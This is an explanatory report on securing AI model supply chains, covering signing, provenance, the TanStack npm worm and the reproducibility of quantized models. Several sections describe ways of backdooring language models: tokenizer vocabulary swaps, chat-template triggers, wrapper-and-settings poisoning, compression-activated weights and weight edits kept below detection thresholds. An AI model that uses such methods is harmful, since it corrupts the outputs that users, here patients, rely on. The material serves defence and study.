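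Chainguard reported the flaw (GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f) on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python software the same day. Older copies need updating. The hospital's may be one of them, because the model-signing program uses Sigstore's Python library for keyless signatures. Each half of the flaw looked harmless on its own, and Chainguard argues that ordinary tools miss such combinations because they examine one repository at a time. The company sells a product that looks for them, but the algebra behind the flaw is easy to check.

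### Revoking a stolen key

When a producer learns that its signing key has been stolen, it can revoke the key by announcing that nobody should trust the key any more. The announcement has to reach every program that checks signatures, which is hard to arrange.

In October 2026, eight keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra turned out to be compromised. Browsers soon blocked them, but Endor Labs' *eMudhra CA Compromise* warns that other programs and libraries often come with their own lists of trusted authorities, which nobody had updated. On 20 October, the makers of the programming language Go released new versions that included a list of the blocked keys, according to Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026), but consumers had to install them to benefit. The hospital's model server may have no internet connection, in which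 case someone has to update its list of revoked keys by hand.

Revoking a key can also block genuine models. If NVIDIA revoked a key it had used for three years, every model it had signed with that key would fail verification. Timestamps allow a finer rule, under which the hospital accepts signatures made before the theft and rejects later ones. The producer then needs to know when the theft happened, and the hospital needs timestamps from an independent authority, because a thief could backdate signatures if signers supplied their own dates.

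### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for distributing software safely even after attackers steal some of the signing keys. It grew out of research in the late 2000s on Linux update systems. These systems often kept a single key on an internet-connected machine so that releases could go out automatically, which meant that anyone who broke into the machine could sign any file.

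Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes TUF's four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys valid for every role | Offline, in hardware, used about once a year |
| Targets | The list of files and their hashes | Offline where possible |
| Snapshot | The current version of those lists | Apart from the root and targets keys |
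| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | Online, because it needs frequent renewal |

The root role also uses a threshold, which means that several people must sign together. With five keys and a threshold of three, a thief needs three keys, and the project can lose two without locking itself out. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

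10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The assumption of independence matters a lot. Five keys in the same model of hardware in the same office could all fall to one burglary or one manufacturing fault, so projects put them in different buildings with different people.

TUF also stops rollback attacks, in which an attacker serves an old signed release as though it were new. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model publishes version 2 because version 1 handles children's referrals badly. Nothing in version 1's signed manifest shows that a newer version exists. The TUF client, the program that fetches updates, stores the highest snapshot number it has received, so if it has received snapshot 12, it rejects snapshot 11. This works only if the client keeps that number, which may be lost if the hospital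 rebuilds its server from an old disk image.

In a freeze attack, the attacker hides the new release by continuing to serve snapshot 12. TUF counters this by making the timestamp statement expire quickly, perhaps after a day, at which point the client should raise an alarm. A thief with the timestamp key can prevent that alarm by signing fresh statements for snapshot 12 until the snapshot expires or the root keyholders replace the stolen key. The hospital could miss an urgent correction until then. Nesbitt describes such a thief as nearly powerless, which is right about malicious files but slightly understates the risk of freezing.

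The client also needs a genuine copy of the first root list, an accurate clock, and staff who heed the warning when a statement has expired. For the producer, offline keys are slow to use. A site that accepts uploads at all hours can't wait for someone to fetch a key, so it may keep its targets keys online, where one break-in can again let an attacker approve files.

### Why someone has to watch the log

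Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records fraudulent signatures as well as genuine ones. If a thief signs a model with the developer's login, the entry shows the developer's identity and a valid certificate, just as a genuine one would. Only the developer knows that it did not release the model, so it has to run a program that searches the log for its own identity, compares each entry with its release records and alerts someone to any mismatch. Without this monitoring, the theft can go unnoticed even though the evidence is public.

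Corgea's write-up of the Java flaw suggests this kind of audit for anyone who suspects that a thief has reused an identity. A volunteer who compresses models as a hobby probably won't set up monitoring, so the hospital should ask about it before relying on the log.

The hospital's software must also require proof that a signature is in the log, since otherwise the thief can keep the signature out of the log. Independent parties need to compare the log's root hashes, because a dishonest operator could show the developer one version of the log and the hospital another.

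Even good monitoring detects misuse only after the thief has signed a release. The hospital can allow time for detection by waiting a few days before installing new releases. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions under any of the published timelines. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, so the hospital might skip it when a release fixes a serious fault and the hospital can confirm that release directly with the producer.

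### The cryptography findings of December 2026

All these defences assume that a thief has to steal a private key and can't calculate it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that puts this in doubt for some current methods. Each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing one program won't remove them.

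The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers to solve. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

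The statement names no algorithms and gives no estimate of how much computing an attack would need, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The secrecy is understandable, but it means the hospital cannot tell whether its supplier's signatures are at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the best public clues. British officials confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that it concerns "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

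Prince's advice is a planning rule, and nobody has published a break of either method. If the advice is right, it applies to much of today's model signing. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes the sets of algorithms that Sigstore lets signers choose from, and its three examples all use elliptic curves.

Hashes appear to be safe. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, relies entirely on hash functions and has versions built on SHA-256. If the findings leave that standard intact, they are very unlikely to have broken SHA-256 in any way that matters here. A hospital that recorded the hash of a verified model can keep using that hash to check its copy.

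### Models signed years earlier

If an attacker can calculate private keys from public ones, every key pair that uses the broken method is compromised without a break-in, and no producer would notice. Throwing away the private key after ten minutes, as in keyless signing, gives no protection because the public key remains in the certificate. The attacker could also calculate the certificate authority's key and issue certificates in anyone's name. The White House memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) similarly warns that quantum computers could defeat authentication as well as read secrets.

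Encrypted messages are already at some risk, because spies can store them now and decrypt them later. But if the hospital verified a model's signature in 2025, that check remains sound even if the signature algorithm is broken in 2028. For checks made after the break, a forgery with a false date will look the same as a genuine signature from 2025.

A timestamp from 2025 would help, but the timestamp authority probably signed it with an old method too, so the attacker could forge that as well. The solution is to renew the evidence while the old method still holds. A timestamp authority with a post-quantum key signs

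H(manifest ‖ old signature ‖ old timestamp) together with today's date

Anyone who later trusts the new key can see that the old signature existed before the break, when only the producer could have made it. The renewal has to happen before the break, because a later timestamp would cover forgeries as well as genuine signatures.

Re-signing is simpler if the producer still exists, because it can check its releases against its own records and sign their manifests again with a post-quantum key. The largest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of about 4.6 kilobytes instead of 64 bytes, a negligible increase for a 4-gigabyte model. The NSA also approves two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures and must never reuse its internal state, so producers need special hardware to run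 them safely.

If the hospital accepts both old and new signatures during the switch, an attacker can ignore the new method and forge the old one. The hospital needs a date after which it refuses old signatures that lack a post-quantum timestamp or a second signature. Trail of Bits adds that attackers can steer software with a free choice of algorithms towards weak combinations, which is why Sigstore offers only fixed sets. Being able to replace an algorithm quickly still matters more than picking the perfect one, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the same lesson from the NSA's warning.

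If the developer has gone out of business, nobody can re-sign the model in its name. The hospital can verify its copy while the old signature can still be trusted, then sign the manifest with its own post-quantum key. Later checks would depend on the hospital's record of that verification, so it should keep the original signature, the certificate and a note of who ran the check.

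## Build provenance, and malware that carried a valid attestation

Attackers can also get a genuine signature by hijacking the producer's build system, without stealing a key or login. The best-known case is SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, put malware on the company's build server. Whenever the server compiled Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored copy, then restored the original, so the stored source code stayed clean. SolarWinds signed the compromised builds with its genuine key and shipped them from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them before the security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December.

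### What provenance adds to a signature

A customer who checked Orion's signature learned only that SolarWinds had signed the file. Build provenance adds a signed record of which build system made the file, from which source and with which parameters. The record is usually an in-toto statement, the same format that model signing uses.

TanStack is a popular family of open-source JavaScript libraries. The provenance for one of its packages lists the builder (GitHub's hosted machines), the source (the TanStack/router repository), the branch (main) and the workflow (the script GitHub runs to test and publish a release). A consumer who knows what these entries should be can reject a package built elsewhere.

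How much the record is worth depends on who wrote it and what could interfere with them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, grades this. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of the build exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; forging the record is trivial |
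| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 provenance is authenticated, so a stranger who uploads a lookalike package cannot get a record that points to the real project's repository. But a Level 2 platform is not required to stop one build from influencing another, or to stop code inside a build from reaching the identity that signs the record. The consumer therefore has to trust everyone who can influence the project's build. A Level 3 platform must prevent both.

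### The attack of 11 May 2026

Attackers used this gap to publish malware through TanStack's own release process. On 10 May, an attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack/router, as anyone can do with a public project on GitHub. One of the project's workflows ran code from such proposals with the project's own permissions before any maintainer had approved them. The attacker's code used those permissions to plant files in a cache of downloaded libraries that different workflows share to save time.

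The next day, maintainers merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow and loaded the planted files from the cache. Code in those files read the workflow's login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, the JavaScript package registry. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Nobody had edited the release workflow or stolen an npm password. TanStack used trusted publishing, which relies on short-lived tokens, but this didn't stop the attack because the malicious code was already running in the build when the token was issued.

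The malware ran as soon as someone installed an infected package. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, then looked up other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. It spread this way to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral and the automation company UiPath. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) also lists guardrails-ai, a Python library developers use to check the output of language models. Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity discovered the attack, found that the malware also attached itself to programming tools such as Claude Code to survive a restart. Deleting the infected package was therefore not enough to clean a machine.

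The malicious TanStack versions came with provenance that passed every cryptographic check. The attackers had presented the workflow's genuine login token to Sigstore, which issued a valid certificate. The provenance record listed the correct builder, repository, branch and workflow.

That was not true of every package the worm reached. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6 of its Python library, and that the upload bypassed the project's normal release process. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to an affected developer's device. A customer who required provenance from Mistral's release workflow would therefore have rejected this version. Mistral's infected JavaScript packages didn't work because they called a file that didn't exist, but the Python package stole credentials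 from any Linux machine that loaded it. It stayed online for roughly three hours.

The attack reached other companies through their own staff. At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates with which OpenAI signs its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but the company replaced them all. It immediately blocked new Mac apps from gaining Apple's approval under the old certificate, but delayed full revocation by a month, to 12 June, because revoking it sooner could have stopped genuine apps from opening. OpenAI had been introducing a rule that makes computers wait before installing newly published packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet. At the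 software company Grafana Labs, the attack led to a ransom demand, though Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders got no further than its GitHub environment.

### Level 3 or Level 2

Kurmi described the malicious packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated the description. If that description were right, Level 3, the framework's highest level, would have failed to provide the one protection that distinguishes it from Level 2.

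The SLSA project replied that the attestations were cryptographically valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attack did three things that the project says Level 3 forbids builds to do: plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, access the platform's secrets, and affect the environment of a later build.

The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its case here is strong. The specification included a rule against poisoned caches, and the attackers reached the release workflow through the cache. The confusion is understandable, because the record that Kurmi reproduces lists the source, workflow, builder and run but not the level, so readers have to know separately what the builder guarantees. A consumer who accepted only Level 3 builders would have rejected the 84 malicious versions, along with every genuine TanStack release built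 the same way.

Even so, Level 3 would have closed only one route into the build. The unsafe workflow that first ran the attacker's code is outside SLSA's scope and could have exposed other credentials. If the malicious code had arrived inside a library that the release legitimately used, an isolated build would still have packaged it, and the platform would have signed an accurate record. Provenance can't show whether the producer meant to run the code that ran. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether someone reviewed a change before it was merged, but it wouldn't have helped either, because the attackers never merged anything into TanStack's source.

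Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also means trusting another party, because a project has to call a shared workflow that someone else maintains. Whoever controls that workflow could compromise every project that depends on it.

### What monitoring could have caught

Both workflow runs that published malware failed. The planted code broke the project's tests, so GitHub skipped the normal publishing step, yet new versions appeared on npm anyway. The SLSA project points out that an alert for any package published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. Standard provenance verification tools don't check whether the run succeeded.

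TanStack had no such alert. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outside researchers noticed the malware after about 20 minutes and told the maintainers, who later acknowledged that it could have gone unnoticed far longer if it hadn't broken the tests. The alert takes little effort to set up and is worth having, but the next attacker can avoid triggering it by not breaking the tests.

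The infected packages also looked unusual. In Kurmi's comparison, a clean version of one package unpacked to 0.87 megabytes and the infected version to 3.2 megabytes, with 23 extra files. A consumer can compare each new release with the last one without knowing how the producer built it. This works well for a small library, where a large new file stands out, but badly for model weights, because retraining changes nearly all the numbers and leaves the file the same size.

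GitHub, which also owns npm, has since changed several defaults. In June 2026, it changed the standard tool for fetching code so that, by default, the tool refuses to load outsiders' code in the kind of workflow that TanStack had left open. GitHub (2026) warns that a workflow can still fetch the same code with other commands, and that the change doesn't cover workflows triggered in other ways, such as by a comment. That month, GitHub also stopped less trusted workflows from writing to caches they share with others. This blocks the second step of the TanStack attack, but Level 3 would also require preventing the build from accessing the signing identity.

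GitHub describes two further measures that apply after an attacker gets in. Staged publishing, which projects must opt into, holds a new npm release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a stolen workflow token isn't enough to publish a release. Version 12 of npm's installer also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows them. A similar rule would not have stopped the malware in Mistral's Python library, because it ran when a program loaded the library.

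### Rebuilding software independently

SolarWinds and TanStack both had clean source code and a corrupted build. Someone else could have exposed either attack by building the same source on separate machines and comparing the results. The check is

H(published file) = H(independent rebuild)

If the hash of a rebuild matches the hash of the original, the original build added nothing that the rebuild didn't. After its breach, SolarWinds redesigned its process to build each release in parallel in separate environments and compare the outputs.

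The comparison needs a reproducible build, one that gives exactly the same bits every time. Ordinary builds often don't, because a program may include the time the compiler ran, the name of the folder on the developer's computer, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Two untampered builds made a minute apart would then have unrelated hashes, and nobody could tell from the hashes whether the difference was harmless or an attack. Developers fix this by setting the recorded time to a constant, sorting the lists and pinning the exact version of every tool.

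Rebuilding can help even without matching hashes. The SLSA project describes rebuilders who compile public source code on their own machines and distribute the results themselves. A customer who took TanStack's packages from such a rebuilder would have avoided the poisoned cache, but would have had to trust the rebuilder instead of the project's release process.

Rebuilding does not detect harmful code that is already in the source, because every honest rebuild will include it. It also fails if all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, because they will all produce the same malicious file.

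The hospital can realistically use this safeguard for the program that loads its model. Its engineers, or a company they hire, can compile llama.cpp from a chosen version of the source and keep the result. The weights are much harder to check this way.

### Why a training run can't be repeated as a check

Like a build, training takes inputs (data, code and settings) and produces a file. An auditor could in principle repeat the training and compare hashes, but the hashes would almost certainly differ, even if everybody was honest.

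One cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in training, the computer can store 256 and 258 but nothing in between. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Training software usually adds long lists of numbers at higher precision, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't remove them. A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of parallel calculations, and some of the fastest methods add the parts in whatever order they finish. Thousands of processors then combine their results over a network, in an order that can depend on the number of machines and how they are connected. Each update to the weights builds on the last, so a difference in the final decimal place can grow over hundreds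 of thousands of updates into visibly different weights.

Engineers can force a fixed order, and small runs on identical hardware and software can then match bit for bit. Matching is much harder for a large model. Machines fail during a run that lasts weeks, and engineers replace them, restart from a saved copy, and sometimes change settings or skip troublesome data. An auditor would have to reproduce all of that, often on hardware that is no longer available. Repeating the run could also cost as much as the original, which is many millions of dollars for a leading model. Few producers publish the training data an auditor would need.

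An auditor can check training with less computation if the producer saves the weights at regular points, because the auditor can then rerun only a few of the segments in between. Suppose there are 1,000 segments, the producer tampered with one, and the auditor reruns 50 at random. The chance of picking the bad one is 5%. If the producer tampered with 20 segments, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 65%. The auditor has to tolerate small rounding differences, and a careful attacker could hide small changes within that tolerance.

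If someone had slipped poisoned examples into the training data, even a perfect rerun on the same data would reproduce the backdoor. It would confirm that the record of the training run was accurate, but would not reveal that the model had been compromised.

Unlike most steps that produce the hospital's model, quantization takes minutes and needs no training data, so the hospital may be able to repeat it.

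### What producers record instead

Since consumers can't repeat the training, they have to rely on records of it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes two sets of signed claims, each tied to the hash of the model. Training claims cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of hardware, and when the run started and ended. Release claims cover the file format, any code that comes with the model, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

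Some of the training claims would appear only as hashes. A producer that wants to keep its settings secret can publish their hash and later reveal the settings to an investigator, who can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. Until then, the hash gives the hospital no information about the settings.

The paper mainly proposes a gate that checks these claims before a model enters a trusted system. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If a trial run in a sealed environment then produces unexpected network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

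This position paper outlines tests that have not yet been run. Because so few producers sign their models, a gate that required complete claims would quarantine nearly everything on Hugging Face, and staff would be tempted to let models through anyway. Tan and colleagues rightly plan to measure how often the gate needs exceptions and how often it stops harmless models.

An AI bill of materials records many of the same facts in an inventory that software can search. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both were first used to list the libraries inside ordinary programs and now have fields for models and datasets. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX for their release claims.

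These inventories are most useful after an incident. When Mistral announced that version 2.4.6 was malicious, it told customers to search stored server images, caches and private copies of the package site as well as running systems. A hospital with an up-to-date inventory could check for that version in minutes, instead of inspecting each machine while any stolen credentials remained usable.

An inventory is much weaker evidence about how a component was made. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, observe that SPDX and CycloneDX list what a product contains but not the process behind it. When an AI agent writes code, the list can name the agent's model, but it won't show which session introduced a change, what tools the agent used or whether a person reviewed the result. They propose a signed log of each session, tied to the change it produced. Both work for JFrog, which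 sells software for storing and distributing packages, and they don't report any use of their design. These omissions matter for models too, because AI now writes much of the code at leading developers, probably including code that prepares data and runs training.

Signing such a record doesn't make it true or complete, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, so the hospital needs to ask of each entry who was in a position to know it, and whether anyone else could check:

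| Entry | Who usually vouches for it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released weights | The producer | Everything; anyone with the file can recompute it |
| Original model behind a quantized copy | Whoever quantized it | Whether the original exists and has a valid signature; repeating the conversion may confirm the link |
| Training data | The producer | Whether a public dataset matches its hash, but not whether the run used that dataset or any other |
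| Software and hardware used in training | The producer, or a separate platform that ran the training | Very little, unless the platform signed the record itself |
| Malware scan | Whoever ran the scanner | Everything, by running the same scanner again |
| Test score | The producer or an outside tester | The score, if the test questions are available |

The entries about training are the hardest to check, and they are also where a developer has the most to hide, such as the use of data without permission. For ordinary software, a separate company such as GitHub often runs the build and signs the provenance, so a dishonest developer can't simply invent it. A large AI developer may train on its own machines and use its own software to record the process. Signing that record makes it harder for the developer to deny later, but doesn't provide independent confirmation that it is true. A third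 party can inspect the evidence and sign a summary for consumers, but only the developer can grant the access it needs.

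## Files and conversions that the signature does not cover

The hospital can verify the developer's signature and still run files the developer never signed. The developer may sign the weights but leave out smaller files that also affect the model's answers. The hospital also wants a compressed copy, and compressing the model creates a new file with a new hash, which the original signature does not cover.

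### One edited entry in a tokenizer

A language model works with numbers, so its tokenizer has a vocabulary that pairs each number with a piece of text. Software uses the vocabulary to turn the referral into numbers and the model's answer back into words. Suppose 501 stands for "urgent" and 502 for "routine". If someone swaps the two entries, the model's correct answer, 501, appears as "routine". The weights haven't changed, so a signature that covers only the weights is still valid.

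In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack for the security company HiddenLayer. Changing one vocabulary entry could redirect web addresses, replace one command with another, or add a hidden action to everything an AI agent did. The attack works on safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, another common model format. It also carries over to fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) normally keeps the old vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a version that changes the input, so that "deny" reaches the model as "allow".

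According to *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for such edits. A complete swap of "urgent" and "routine" would be obvious as soon as the hospital tried a few referrals with known answers. An edit to a rarer word, such as the name of an uncommon condition, could easily go undetected in that test. Comparing the vocabulary with the developer's original would reveal both edits and takes less work than testing.

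### Chat templates that change the instructions

The chat template runs every time someone uses the model, and it can add instructions that the user never sees. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a few lines to the template that took effect only when a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. Across eighteen models, the phrase cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, accuracy showed no measurable drop, so the models would have passed ordinary tests. The Malspark scan later found malicious templates in public models.

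Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them. The researchers then removed the models. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

A template is readable text, so the hospital can extract it from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, and every change would raise an alarm. Those alarms are a real problem for a site that hosts millions of files, but a hospital with one model can have an engineer read the changed lines once. Even a large site may find the task manageable. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026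 but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review and publish a list of safe ones.

### Signing the whole bundle

Most deployments also have wrapper code, which builds the prompt, sends it to the model and formats the answer for display. The wrapper usually reads its settings from a separate file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered a wrapper and its settings file so that together they changed answers after the model had produced them. Neither file alone revealed the full trigger. They tested this on fifteen text and image models, including some that run only on the supplier's servers, using harmless changes such as a visible banner or an extra disclaimer.

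With no defence, the altered output appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it appeared in 73% to 82%. A check that ignores both altered files shouldn't affect the result, and the paper attributes such shortfalls to the way software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. The drop therefore doesn't show that partial signing gives partial protection.

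Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole bundle (weights, wrapper and settings) and verifying it at the time of use blocks the attack. They give no measurements, but their reasoning from the design is sound, because any edit changes a hash in the signed manifest. As with any signature, the hospital must also accept only signers it has reason to trust.

The OMS format can list every file in a release, so partial signing is mostly due to habit. People exclude files they expect to edit, or they add new ones later. CoSAI suggests that distributors reject uploads containing files that the manifest doesn't list. The hospital should apply the same rule, since an extra script could change what runs without altering any signed file.

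The hospital will also have reasons to make its own edits, perhaps to add its definition of "urgent" to the template. Editing the developer's file would make verification fail every time, and staff might then turn the check off. It is better to keep the original release unchanged, store the hospital's template and wrapper separately, and sign a second manifest that covers everything the server will load.

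### Can anyone reproduce a compressed copy?

The volunteer who made the hospital's 4-bit copy could sign it, but that signature would show only that the file came from the volunteer. A dishonest volunteer could alter some weights during compression, and the signature would still be valid. To verify that the copy was made from the original, someone has to repeat the compression from the developer's weights and get the same file.

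Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often an outsider could do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, left out two that had no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198. They checked whether each repository provided the original weights, the exact version of the conversion software, any calibration data, and a record of how the software had been compiled. None provided all four.

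This result is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the software version or how it was compiled. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards gave the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the relevant arithmetic setting. By the paper's more generous count, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories, so most publishers had shared the large, valuable inputs but left out a few lines of technical detail.

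Despite the zero, an outsider can reproduce some of the files by guessing the missing details and trying several combinations until the hashes match. This worked for at least three of the 198 files, and Liu and Tsai didn't try it on most of the others.

### The two missing settings

They then tried to reproduce eight files, one roughly 4-bit and one 8-bit from each of four repositories that published more than most. The repositories held Qwen models of different sizes, all compressed by the same publisher. When they followed the model cards exactly, they reproduced only one of the eight, an 8-bit file.

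One missing detail was the precision the publisher had chosen for each tensor, a block of numbers that makes up part of the weights. The 4-bit files are labelled Q4_K_M, the name of a standard preset, but publishers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision. For the smallest Qwen model, the preset reproduced 260 of the 335 tensors. With the publisher's actual choices, all 335 matched. Liu and Tsai could read those choices from the finished file, but not from the preset's name.

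The other detail was a compiler setting that controls rounding. llama.cpp stores the weights in small blocks. Each weight becomes a short whole number, or code, and the block has a shared scale, so that roughly

weight ≈ scale × code

The program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. Two candidates may be almost equally good, and a tiny rounding difference can decide between them. Such differences arise because some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, take a = b = 1.01 and c = −1.02:

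Rounding twice: 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and 1.02 − 1.02 = 0

Rounding once: 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001

Both calculations are valid, but they can produce different scales and therefore different files. In a separate test with default settings, an Apple computer and an ordinary Linux computer produced different files for three of four compression types. Telling the compiler to round twice everywhere made the two computers' files identical for all four types. The effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

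With the recipe and the rounding setting supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most servers. On arm64, the type in Apple's newer computers, they reproduced five. In two of the three arm64 failures, one tensor stored blocks of zeros with different but equivalent codes. The remaining file failed on both types of processor. An older version of llama.cpp had produced it, and that version's output also depended on which instructions the publisher's processor supported. None of the six configurations they tried came close to reproducing it.

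Eight files from one publisher are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since this publisher discloses more than most. But the experiment shows that the obstacle is mainly missing information, which publishers could easily supply for new files. A proposed change to llama.cpp would make the consistent rounding automatic, though its maintainers had not adopted it by September 2026.

### What the volunteer's manifest needs

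Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of the inputs as well as the finished file. Others could then repeat the compression and publish signed results in a transparency log, and the hospital could rely on those results instead of repeating the work itself.

| Input | What to record | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The hash of the exact file that went into the conversion | Nothing ties the copy to the developer's signed release |
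| Recipe | The precision of every tensor, not just the preset's name | A rebuild may store some tensors at the wrong precision |
| Calibration data | The hash of the finished calibration file, with the file itself available | A rebuild may choose different scales |
| Software environment | The version of llama.cpp, compiler, processor type and rounding setting | Honest rebuilds may differ |
| Tokenizer, template and other settings | The hash or full content of each | Someone could change the model's behaviour without touching the weights |

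The calibration file, which llama.cpp users call an imatrix, records how much each part of the model matters when it processes sample text, so that compression can preserve the important parts more accurately. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one file from the same text, all 186 entries were slightly different, typically by about 0.005%. Compressing the model with the recalculated file changed 141 of its 335 tensors. The volunteer therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just the sample text.

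Recording an input doesn't make it safe. A volunteer could choose calibration data that keeps the copy accurate on adult referrals but makes it less accurate on children's, list that data honestly, and produce a copy that everyone can reproduce. The developer's weights could also be harmful. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built weights that cause harmful behaviour only after compression, and an honest rebuild would reproduce that behaviour exactly.

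Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in the GGUF file, partly because the conversion program writes a folder name from the publisher's computer into the file's other data. They took the tokenizer and template from the published copy, so a tampered template would have passed their test. The hospital therefore has to compare the tokenizer and template with the developer's separately.

The hospital can get a trustworthy copy more easily by downloading the developer's full release, verifying the signature, compressing the weights with its own build of llama.cpp and signing the result. It doesn't need to match the volunteer's file, because it knows what went into its own. This takes a larger download and some engineering time. The hospital also has to test the new copy's accuracy, as it should with any copy. Some developers make compressed versions themselves, so no volunteer is needed. IBM's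 *gguf* describes an automated pipeline that converts, tests and publishes compressed Granite models.

### Why a close match is not enough

If two honest copies can differ slightly, the hospital might want to accept any copy that is close to its own rebuild. Liu and Tsai tested how well this would work. In one 4-bit model, rounding differences changed about 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Deliberately moving a weight to the next available code typically changed it by about twenty times as much. Counting the large changes could therefore separate random tampering from honest differences, but only when enough weights had been tampered with.

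When the verifier knew the version and the type of build, the method reliably detected random changes to as few as about 0.02% of the weights in each tensor. The threshold rose to about 0.2% when the verifier had to allow for many possible builds. An attacker could then hide around two million changes in a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights.

A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word, keeping each change below the detection threshold. The altered model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack succeeded on two of three prompts. They didn't test it on a model that sorts referrals, but such a model also chooses between a few words. A small shift towards "routine" could matter most in borderline cases.

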